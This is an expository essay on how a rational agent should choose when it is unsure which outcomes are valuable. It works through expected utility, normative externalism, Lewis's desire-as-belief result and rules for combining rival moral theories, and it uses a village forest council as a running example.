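# How a rational agent should act when it is unsure which outcomes are desirable

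## The decision problem when the aim itself is in doubt

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a group such as a council or company. Most of the theory deals with ignorance of the facts, where the agent knows what it wants but not what will happen. Under value uncertainty, the agent does not know which outcomes are worth bringing about, so it might be unable to choose even if it could perfectly predict what each option would lead to.

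*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government considering a carbon tax. Its members know that the tax would make people alive now poorer and future people better off. They do not know how to weigh the two groups' interests against each other, and more climate science will not settle that. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this kind of uncertainty is the normal condition, because ethics is difficult and thoughtful people disagree about it.

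Moral philosophers, economists and mathematicians have studied how an agent should act when it is unsure which outcomes are desirable. Most of them start from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, and many of their disputes are about how much of that theory still applies when the utilities themselves are in doubt.

### Expected utility

In the standard set-up an agent faces several options. The world may be in any of several states, which are outside the agent's control, and each option combined with each state produces an outcome. The agent has a credence in every state, that is, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and these credences add up to 1. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An option's expected utility is then the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by credence:

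EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + Cr(S₂) × U(O₂) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the states, and O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes of option A in those states. According to the theory, a rational agent picks an option that maximizes this sum.

In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone finds a mushroom and is 80% confident that it is an edible paddy straw and 20% confident that it is a death cap. A good meal has utility 1, going hungry has −1 and dying has −100. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, compared with −1 for leaving it alone. The person should therefore leave it alone, even though it is probably edible.

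A cautious person could reach the same answer by considering only the worst case, but that rule gives bad answers in other cases. Suppose 100 sheep have drunk contaminated water and will die without an antidote, and each treated sheep still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. In the worst case the whole flock dies whether or not it is treated, so a farmer who considers only the worst case has no reason to give the antidote. Expected utility avoids this problem because it takes into account how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it is.

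Utility in this sense has no special connection with pleasure or self-interest. Thoma explains in *Decision Theory* that many theorists understand the theory as an account of instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever they are. A saint and a miser can both satisfy it, but each needs to have ends that are detailed enough to put numbers on.

### What the numbers mean

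A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between options when their results are uncertain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose the utilities are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet. Carrying the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The advice is therefore arbitrary unless the differences between the utilities represent something real.

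Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that numerical utilities measured anything. In their view, we can learn from a person's choices that she likes tea better than coffee, but not how much better. Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by considering choices between gambles, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of his method in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with three holidays. You prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Someone offers you either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until you have no preference between them. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

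The method works only for an agent with orderly preferences, and von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out how orderly. They needed four main conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
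- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble on B is at least as good as the same gamble on A, when both gambles otherwise pay the same third thing.

They proved that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. (The proof also assumes that the agent cares only about the final odds of each outcome, however many stages a lottery has.) The theorem lets us argue for maximising expected utility by arguing that preferences should be consistent, which is easier to defend.

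The axioms of expected utility theory are open to dispute. Transitivity has the strongest argument for it: an agent who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up back where it began, only poorer. Completeness is easier to doubt, since a reasonable person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Independence conflicts with a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people would take $2,400 for certain over a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people would take 33 tickets that pay $2,500 over 34 that pay $2,400. The second choice is the first with a $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets on both sides, so by Independence the preference should not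 change. Whether these people are making a mistake is still disputed.

Even for a perfectly consistent agent, the theorem fixes the utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves every preference as it was, so the holidays could score 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 0.75 and 1. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to temperature. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it means nothing to call the warmer day "twice as hot". Thoma points out that the ratio between differences does carry over from one scale to another. In the umbrella case, carrying the umbrella sits halfway between the wet walk and the free one on the original numbers, but a third of the way up on the altered numbers. The two sets of numbers therefore represent different preferences, which is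 why they lead to different choices.

This procedure doesn't link one agent's scale to another's. Two people could have identical preferences over every holiday and every lottery, even if the holidays range from torture to a dream come true for one person and from bad to quite bad for the other. The same problem arises when a single agent has to consult two utility functions.

### A right choice that is certain not to be best

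In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns utilities of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to relief and −100 to death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would be better for the patient.

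The case shows that an agent should not always choose the option most likely to be best, since drug A is the right choice but has no chance of being the best. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, makes the same point with ten miners who face rising water and are all in one of two shafts, equally likely to be either. Closing the first floodgate would save all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing the second floodgate would do the reverse. Closing a third would save nine wherever they are. The expected number of survivors is five, five and nine. Closing the third gate is right, even though one miner is certain to die who could have been saved if the agent had known where the miners were.

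Many philosophers separate senses of "ought" to remove the apparent contradiction between saying that Jill ought to prescribe drug A and saying that she ought to prescribe the cure. What she ought to do depends on the facts, known or unknown, in the objective sense, on her credences in the belief-relative sense, and on the credences that her evidence supports in the evidence-relative sense. These can all differ. Suppose that C is in fact the cure, that a well-run but misleading trial makes it 99% likely that B is, and that Jill has not taken in the trial and still thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure. She ought to prescribe C in the objective sense, B in the evidence-relative sense, since its expected utility given her evidence is now 98, and A in the belief-relative sense.

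Parfit held that the objective sense is the ideal of a moral theory but has little practical importance. (What he called the "subjective" sense is the evidence-relative one, which depends on what the agent has reason to believe.) He had a good reason: a person who is deciding cannot aim at the truth as opposed to what she has reason to believe, because she cannot tell them apart. Blame follows a similar pattern, since most people would blame Jill for prescribing B on a coin-toss even if the patient recovered. Some philosophers still insist that "ought" has only one proper sense and argue over which it is. The study of value uncertainty needs only some standard that depends on what the agent believes or has evidence for. Without one, the only advice for an agent in doubt would be to do the right thing.

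### Moving the doubt from facts to values

Suppose a village council owns a forest. It can cut all of it, cut part of it or leave it standing, and it knows exactly what would follow from each choice, including the income, the jobs and the species lost. But it does not know how to value these outcomes. It has two candidate value functions, or ways of scoring the outcomes, either of which might be correct. On the human-use candidate, the forest matters only for what people get out of it, while on the ecosystem candidate, a flourishing forest is also good in itself.

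Both candidates resemble serious positions in environmental ethics. Cecchinato (2023), in *Consequentialism and Climate Change*, contrasts Peter Singer, for whom habitats matter only because conscious creatures depend on them, with Avram Hiller, for whom the flourishing of an ecosystem is part of what makes an outcome good. The human-use candidate is narrower than Singer's view, since he would count the animals as well as the villagers.

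| Option | Human-use candidate | Ecosystem candidate | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut all | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Cut part | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The scores are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so the numbers in the middle row can be read as comparisons with gambles between the other two options. On the human-use candidate, cutting part of the forest is exactly as good as a 60% chance of cutting it all and a 40% chance of leaving it alone. On the ecosystem candidate, cutting part is exactly as good as a 70% chance of leaving it alone and a 30% chance of cutting it all.

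If the council gives each candidate a credence of one half, cutting part has the highest average, although it is the best option under neither candidate. Philosophers call this average expected choiceworthiness, where "choiceworthiness" means the strength of the reasons for an option. With credence p in the human-use candidate, the averages are 10p for cutting all, 7 − p for cutting part and 10 − 10p for leaving. Cutting part therefore has the highest average whenever p is between 1/3 and 7/11 (roughly 33% to 64%). Outside that range, the option with the highest average is the one that is best under the more probable candidate.

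The forest case resembles Jill's problem but is less extreme. Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, reserves the name "Jackson case" for choices in which the agent ought to take an option it knows is not the best, and in which anything else would be unacceptably reckless. MacAskill and colleagues give a closer match. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne all of it produces 50 units of welfare for Anne and none for Charlotte, splitting it produces 49 for each, and giving Charlotte all of it produces 100 for Charlotte and none for Anne. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Averaged over the two views, the total welfare that counts is 73.5 for splitting the drug and 50 for giving it all to either patient. Splitting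 is slightly wrong on both views, but each alternative is extremely wrong on one of them.

A unit of Anne's welfare is worth the same on both of Susan's views, so Susan has a natural unit in which to add, but the council does not. Its average assumes that a point on the human-use candidate is worth as much as a point on the ecosystem candidate. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not support that assumption, because each column has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so anyone who adds the numbers needs to justify putting them on a common scale. Some philosophers would object even earlier and deny that moral doubt should affect what the council ought to do at all.

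### Where doubt about value comes from

The council's doubt is moral, because it wants to do what is right but does not know what that is. In Field's medical example, a patient with a rare disorder asks a doctor to amputate a healthy leg. The doctor knows that respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm both matter, but she cannot tell which matters more here. Nobody can run a test to find out. Argument and reflection may shift her credences, but she should not expect them to settle the question before the appointment ends.

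The same table could describe a steward who manages the forest for an owner abroad. The steward has no moral doubts and wants to do what the owner would like, but does not know whether she cares more about the income or the trees. The obvious remedy is to ask her. Asking may be expensive or slow, and she may answer carelessly, but there is a fact about her wishes, and she is better placed than the steward to know it.

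Or the owner may be deciding for herself, thirty years before she retires to a house at the forest's edge. She knows what she likes now, but not whether she will want money in the bank or woods outside the window when she retires, and nobody can tell her yet. She could wait to find out, but the timber price might not hold until then. Her choice may also change her tastes, since someone who has lived beside a felled hillside for decades may stop minding it.

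The steward and the owner are arguably ignorant only of facts about somebody's psychology, while the council is in doubt about value itself. The steward's aim, to satisfy the owner, is fixed, and "the owner loves the trees" is a state of the world much like "drug B is the cure". But treating the steward's doubt as factual doesn't make the calculation any easier, because an owner who loves the trees and an owner who loves the income are two possible people with two utility functions. To average over them, the steward needs a common scale just as much as the council does.

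## Deciding whether doubt about value should affect the choice

Some philosophers think the council should not average its two candidates, because its doubt makes no difference to what it ought to do. On their view, if the human-use candidate is correct, the council ought to cut all of the forest, and if the ecosystem candidate is correct, it ought to leave the forest alone.

This view is called normative externalism. *Running Risks Morally* (Weatherson 2014) defends it as the claim that what people ought to do does not depend on what they think they ought to do, or, in key respects, on what their evidence suggests about it. Externalists usually accept that doubt about facts matters, so they agree that Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug. But they hold that Susan, who doubts whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts, ought to give the whole vial to Charlotte if it counts as much as a human's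 and to Anne if it counts for nothing, and that splitting the vial is wrong in both cases.

### Arguments for ignoring the doubt

Weatherson argues that a permissible act does not become wrong because the agent thought it might be, so there is no separate wrong of moral recklessness. Suppose Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly holds sweetener but might hold arsenic. Using it would be seriously wrong, even if it turns out to hold sweetener. Martha wants a steak and, having studied the arguments, is almost certain that eating meat is permissible. An opponent could argue by analogy that Martha should order the tofu, which she knows to be permissible. Weatherson rejects the analogy because Martha does nothing wrong by ordering steak if eating meat is in fact permissible.

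He first attacks the simplest rule that would support choosing the tofu, namely that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. If Martha accepts this rule and knows that she has a slight doubt about steak, she can deduce that steak is wrong, so she is no longer in doubt. Anyone who accepted the rule would have to be certain one way or the other about every such question, which is absurd when the questions are hard. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, agrees that the rule fails, and he thinks a better one would also consider how wrong each option might be and how strong the reasons for it might be.

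Weatherson's main argument is about motives. Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and the example assumes that she doesn't need to. If she turns down the steak, she does so to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be, and not for the cow's sake. The philosopher Michael Smith called this kind of motive a fetish, because good people care about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends, not about rightness as such. Weatherson finds the same oddity in Bob, who is deciding whether to stop at an art gallery. Bob is confident that the visit would do him no particular good, but he gives a little credence to a theory on which appreciating art is itself part of well-being. Weatherson thinks this gives Bob no reason to go.

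Sepielli replies that Martha can be moved by the cow's suffering itself, to a degree that reflects her credence that it matters. People often respond to factual doubt this way. Someone who does not believe a shop is open may still drive there because it might be. Sepielli also denies that caring about rightness is clearly a vice, and he denies that a bad motive for following a rule would show the rule to be false. His point about the cow seems enough to answer the objection. A council that cuts only part of its forest may be acting for the sake of the villagers and the trees, without thinking about rightness in the abstract.

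Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that what people ought to do does not depend on their moral beliefs. If it did, those who do terrible things in the sincere belief that they are right would be blameless, and she holds that they are not. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, agrees that it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi because he was very confident in his moral views. But Sepielli thinks this counts only against rules that use whatever credences a person happens to have. In his view, blame depends on how well grounded the confidence is, so he would use probabilities that do not depend on anyone's actual confidence.

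This answers Harman, but it requires some account of what makes a moral claim more or less probable. Sepielli gives the example of a standard objection to pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. If that objection turns out to be mistaken, it is more probable that pushing him is right, but not certain, because other objections may still be sound. Sepielli does not offer a full theory of how such probabilities arise.

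Brian Hedden objects that most rules that use moral credences have to compare how wrong an act is on one theory with how wrong it is on another, and he doubts that such comparisons are possible. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, counts this among the serious obstacles. But the objection doesn't establish that doubt about value never matters, because some choices, such as Susan's, have a natural unit for making the comparison.

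### Arguments for counting it

Those who think doubt about value should count usually argue that the reasons for counting factual doubt apply here too. Telling the council to follow the correct values is as useless as telling Jill to prescribe the cure. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, gives a further reason, which he calls the enkratic conception of rationality, that what it is rational to do depends on what the agent believes about the objective worth of its options. An externalist could accept this and still hold that Martha does nothing *morally* wrong by ordering the steak. Weatherson dislikes this compromise because he finds it implausible that ordering it would make her irrational but in no way immoral.

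William MacAskill and Toby Ord object that externalists have to treat two very similar kinds of doubt differently. In their example, Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If only factual doubt counts, she might have reason to spend a great deal on finding out which kind she has, which seems bizarre. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, answers that finding out may not help her, because if her doubt is moral, what she ought to do depends on a moral truth that she still does not know. Even if externalists must accept the odd result, it is hardly decisive against their view.

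### When beliefs about facts depend on beliefs about value

Podgorski has an argument that does not rely on an analogy with factual doubt. An angel leaves a present in a box on Heloise's doorstep and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. Heloise knows that the angel is honest and understands perfectly what is good. She hears a squeal that only two creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip, so one of them must be inside. Opening the box will release it. She has a credence of one half in each of two theories. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are swapped.

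Heloise should obviously open the box, but an externalist who maximises expected value would leave it closed. Heloise thinks each creature is equally likely to be inside. If Theory A is true, opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, compared with 0 for leaving it closed. If Theory B is true, the result is the same. Now suppose that an equally well-informed and honest devil brings a present and promises that it contains something very bad. Heloise's credences about the contents are exactly as before, so any rule based only on those credences must treat the two presents alike and will be wrong about one of them, however it weighs risk.

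The council could face the same problem. Suppose an adviser who knows the correct values writes "cut all" or "leave", whichever is right, in a sealed note. The council can either commit to following the note before reading it or cut part of the forest.

| Option | If the human-use candidate is correct | If the ecosystem candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the note: actual value | 10 | 10 |
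| Follow the note: expected value, ignoring moral credences | 5 | 5 |
| Cut part | 6 | 7 |

Cutting part is dominated, because following the note is better whichever candidate is correct. But the council thinks the note is equally likely to say "cut all" or "leave", and on the correct candidate one of these instructions is worth 10 and the other 0. An externalist would therefore assign following the note an expected value of 5 and recommend cutting part.

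Counting the moral doubt does not automatically fix this. If the council scores the note at 5 on each candidate and averages the scores, the note still gets 5, against 6.5 for cutting part. Podgorski proposes scoring each option on a candidate using the agent's credences about facts conditional on that candidate being correct. The note is certain to say "cut all" if the human-use candidate is correct and "leave" if the ecosystem candidate is correct. Each is worth 10 on the relevant candidate, so the average is now 10. The same method gives +1 for opening the angel's present and −2 for opening the devil's. It makes no difference when the agent's beliefs about facts and values are independent.

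Such dependence also occurs in cases without angels. Podgorski imagines a friend, wiser than he is, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she thinks is most worthy. His best guess about where she is depends on which causes he thinks are worthy. Robinson adds that someone must deliver an urgent message to such a friend. The messenger should presumably go where the friend is most likely to be, but the messenger's credences about where that is depend on their credences in moral theories.

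One response open to externalists is to accept the strange verdict and deny that beliefs about goodness should guide anyone. They can cite Huckleberry Finn, whom many readers admire for helping his friend Jim escape from slavery even though Huck believes that helping him is wrong. Podgorski thinks the case shows that beliefs about rightness are not all that matters, but not that they do not matter at all. He also points out that Heloise could know that opening the devil's present would be cruel and unfair without knowing what was in it, and caring about cruelty does not seem fetishistic.

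Externalists could also borrow Podgorski's remedy but use only credences conditional on the *true* theory. Podgorski replies with a story in which hedonism is true. Tom is a hedonist, but Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable. They think a neighbour's locked-up book contains the moral truth, and Tom suggests stealing it. Tom will be pleased if the book agrees with him and will go on a rampage if it doesn't. Huck expects it to disagree. But he is almost certain that if hedonism is true, the book agrees with Tom, so under this rule he ought to join in the theft. He would be doing something he expects to be both wrong and harmful, and no sensible motive would explain it.

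A further response is that rational people are never uncertain about morality, so Heloise's doubt is a mistake. The long disagreement among thoughtful people is one good reason to reject this, and Tarsney gives others. Many societies once accepted practices that now seem repugnant, such as slavery. People are also overconfident in areas where researchers can check. When asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, they give one that excludes it far more than 10% of the time.

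Robinson's own response is the most promising. She thinks Podgorski has left out the important fact that the angel is trustworthy. Heloise is certain of this, so the externalist can assign +1 to opening the present without considering creatures or theories. This gives the right answer, but Heloise now opens the present because something good will happen, whatever that is, and this closely resembles the motive that Weatherson condemns. Robinson concludes that externalists can escape the problem if they define more carefully when a doubt is relevant to a choice. Podgorski's argument therefore does not refute externalism, but an externalist who uses Robinson's reply can no longer comfortably rely on the charge of fetishism.

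### Lewis's result about desire and belief

An agent that takes its doubt about value into account needs credences in claims such as "it is good that the forest stands", and those credences must affect what it wants. David Hume thought that beliefs and desires were separate, and that no belief rationally requires a desire. In papers published in 1988 and 1996, David Lewis examined a simple version of the opposite view, on which a rational agent desires something exactly to the degree that it believes the thing is good. He concluded that this view contradicts the standard account of learning.

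Bradley and List give a short derivation in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009). Let A be a claim such as "the forest will be standing next year", and let A° be the claim that A is good. D(A) is how much the agent desires A, on a scale from 0 to 1. D′ and Cr′ are the agent's desires and credences after it learns that A is true.

1. Desire as belief: D(A) = Cr(A°), and this still holds after the agent learns something, so D′(A) = Cr′(A°).
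2. Invariance: learning that A is true does not change how much the agent desires A, so D′(A) = D(A).
3. Bayesian updating: the new credence in A° is the old credence in A° on the assumption that A is true, so Cr′(A°) = Cr(A° | A).
4. Therefore Cr(A° | A) = Cr′(A°) = D′(A) = D(A) = Cr(A°).

The last line means that A and A° are independent, so whether the forest stands must have no bearing on whether it is good that it stands. An agent can start out with such beliefs, but ordinary learning can make A and A° dependent. Suppose a villager has a credence of 1/2 in each claim and regards them as independent, which gives each of the four combinations a credence of 1/4. A reliable informant then tells her that at least one of the claims is true. This eliminates the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with 1/3 each. Her credence in A° is now 2/3, but her credence in A°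 given A is still 1/2, so she can no longer satisfy both desire as belief and Invariance.

The contradiction disappears only in trivial cases, such as when the agent is already certain whether A is good. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion.

### Ways around the result

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that Lewis keeps A° fixed while the agent's credences change, but on some theories of value it is not fixed. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", then what the sentence expresses depends on the speaker's attitudes, and it can shift so that desire and credence stay equal. Lewis anticipated this answer and thought it too easy, because nothing would make the shifting claim a claim about *objective* goodness. Hájek and Pettit reply that the answer works even if it is easy. They admit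 the familiar difficulty that if each person is reporting his or her own approval, two people who argue about whether something is good are not strictly contradicting each other. The proposal also suits the council poorly, because the council wants to know whether the ecosystem candidate is correct, and that question needs to stay the same while it looks for the answer.

Bradley and List keep the question fixed and separate facts from values. They describe each possible world by a factual state and an evaluative state, and they set the world's probability to the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a purely factual claim then never changes a credence about value, so independence holds. The informant's message in the example falls outside this rule because it mixes a fact with a value. If facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List would give up Invariance instead, since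 learning A would then unsurprisingly change how good A seems. The council with the sealed note is in this position, because if it reads "cut all", it learns that the human-use candidate is correct.

*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2016) gives another reason to doubt Invariance, based on the decision theory that Lewis himself used. Richard Jeffrey, who developed that theory, measured the desirability of a claim by how welcome the news of its truth would be. People who are already almost certain that they will survive the day would be only slightly pleased to hear that they will. As a claim becomes certain, its desirability approaches that of no news at all, so learning that A is true generally changes the desirability of A.

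Rejecting Invariance removes Lewis's contradiction, but Stefánsson and Bradley show that it is still wrong to equate how desirable something is with the agent's credence that it is good. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. Their companions are about 90% sure that it would be good to save Ann, and they think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving her alone. The equation would then require them to be about 180% sure that saving both is good, which is impossible. It fails because it treats goodness as all or nothing. The same problem arises for attempts to rescue the equation with causal decision theory, which considers what an act would bring about rather than what it is evidence for.

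Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a better equation, in which a rational agent desires something to the degree that equals its *expected* goodness:

D(A) = g₁ × Cr(G₁ | A) + g₂ × Cr(G₂ | A) + …

Here G₁ is the claim that the world is good to degree g₁, and so on for the other degrees. The council's average of 6.5 for cutting part has this form, and the council can calculate it without having to set its desire for anything equal to its credence that the thing is good.

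Lewis's argument therefore rules out an agent whose desire for each thing is its credence that the thing is good, and who also satisfies Invariance whatever it learns. It does not rule out a much more complex agent, who has credences in several value functions, updates those credences by Bayes's rule and chooses by the average.

Broome's equation has its own difficulty when combined with Jeffrey's measure. Learning A changes the desirability of A but leaves every credence conditional on A unchanged, so the right-hand side of the equation seems to stay the same. Stefánsson and Bradley solve this by measuring the degrees of goodness afresh after each piece of learning, so that a world's degree can change even if the ranking of worlds does not. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions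 can all hold only in trivial cases. Philosophers who want desire to follow expected goodness may therefore have to give up one of those conditions, or let the content of the goodness claims change as the agent learns.

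## Choosing a rule for combining rival values

An agent that has credences in several value functions still needs a rule for turning those credences into a choice. Averaging is one such rule, but other rules lead to different choices even in a small problem. Suppose the council has a credence of 0.51 in the human-use candidate and 0.49 in the ecosystem candidate. As before, cutting all, cutting part and leaving score 10, 6 and 0 on the human-use candidate, and 0, 7 and 10 on the ecosystem candidate.

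| Rule | Results for cutting all, cutting part, leaving | Choice | Information the rule uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 10, 6, 0 (human-use scores only) | Cut all | Which candidate is most credible, and what is best on it |
| My Favourite Option | 0.51, 0, 0.49 | Cut all | Credences, and what is best on each candidate |
| Borda rule | 1.02, 1.00, 0.98 | Cut all | Credences, and each candidate's full ranking |
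| Expected choiceworthiness | 5.1, 6.49, 4.9 | Cut part | Credences, and the sizes of differences on a common scale |
| Worst case | 0, 6, 0 | Cut part | Scores on a common scale, without credences |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent follows whichever candidate it finds most credible. Under My Favourite Option, it chooses whatever is most likely to be best. The Borda rule comes from elections and treats the candidates as voters. Here an option gets two points for coming first on a candidate, one for coming second and none for coming last, and the points count in proportion to the agent's credence. Expected choiceworthiness is the average used earlier:

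EC(A) = Cr(T₁) × CW₁(A) + Cr(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

T₁, T₂ and so on are the candidate value functions, and CW₁(A) is option A's score on T₁. Under the worst-case rule, the agent picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The agent would cut part of the forest even if it were 99% sure that the human-use candidate was right.

Averaging requires the candidates' scores to share a common unit, while the worst-case rule requires a common zero as well. Suppose we add 20 to every ecosystem score, which doesn't change what that candidate recommends. All three averages rise by 9.8, so cutting part still has the highest. But the lowest scores become 10, 6 and 0, so the worst-case rule now selects cutting everything.

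Catholic theologians argued over similar rules in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jansenists held that people should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

### The case for averaging

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option ignore how much is at stake. Suppose someone has 49% credence that a species of animal has moral standing, and could very slightly benefit a human by massively harming the animals. Both rules would allow the harm, which seems reckless.

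MacAskill and colleagues also give a positive argument for averaging. We use expected utility for uncertainty about biology, history and the weather, whatever kind of claim is in doubt, so an exception for moral claims would be arbitrary. Even if moral truths are necessary, we can assign them probabilities, as we can with the digits of π, which are necessary too. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, a 2025 article, describes the claim for averaging as conditional on expected utility being the right response to factual doubt. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, and would use a more cautious theory for values if it turned out to be right for facts.

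One objection to averaging is that it demands too much. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries ought to give much of their income to those in extreme poverty. Since everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, the objection is that anyone with the slightest credence in Singer's conclusion would have to give. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a donor should also have some credence in the view that, all things considered, she has more reason to spend the money on herself and her family. Whether she should give under averaging then depends on how confident she is in Singer's argument. In a rough calculation that assumes saving a child's life costs $3,200, they find that a 10% credence is enough to favour giving, but that below 1% it may be appropriate to keep the money.

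Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, points out that the objection about stakes assumes an exchange rate between the units of rival theories, which the theories do not usually supply. A supporter of My Favourite Theory can therefore set it aside. Other objections do not depend on comparing stakes.

### Dividing theories and options

One of these objections is that the verdict can depend on how the agent divides up the theories. Suppose the council notices that its human-use candidate comes in two versions, and gives a credence of 0.26 to the one concerned mainly with income and 0.25 to the one concerned mainly with jobs. Both versions rank cutting everything first. But the ecosystem candidate, at 0.49, is now the favourite, so under My Favourite Theory the council should leave the forest alone.

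My Favourite Option still selects cutting everything after this change, because the chance that cutting everything is best is still 0.51. But dividing the options as well can change its choice. Suppose the council could sell the timber to an exporter, who pays more, or to a local sawmill, which employs more people. If selling to the exporter has a 0.26 chance of being best and selling to the sawmill has a 0.25 chance, leaving the forest becomes the option most likely to be best.

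Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed that two theories count as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues respond with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Tracy must choose between two distributions, and all 98 versions favour the more equal one. But the versions disagree in some rare cases, so they count as separate theories. Utilitarianism is therefore Tracy's favourite theory, and she has to choose the less equal distribution, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

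Gustafsson answers that anyone troubled by this must be relying on one of two ideas. One is My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. The other is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a natural way to count theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. This reply is fair, but it still requires an account of what the natural way is.

The Borda rule has a similar weakness. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a runaway train will kill five people unless Sophie flips a switch, which kills one person on another track, or pushes a large man into its path. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flipping the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in each of two Kantian views, which both rank doing nothing first. The simpler one treats the other two options as equally bad, and the subtler one ranks pushing last.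 To deal with ties, MacAskill and colleagues score an option by the number of options below it minus the number above it. Weighted by credence, flipping the switch gets 0.5, doing nothing 0.4 and pushing −0.9. But if the switch can go left or right and these count as two options, the rule favours doing nothing, which rises to 0.6 while each way of flipping the switch stays at 0.5.

They repair the rule by giving every option a size and, when an option is split into several, dividing its size among them. The switch then wins regardless of how many ways it can move. Gustafsson objects to the same device in a related rescaling method because he sees no independent reason to assign the sizes one way rather than another.

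### Cycles and sequences of choices

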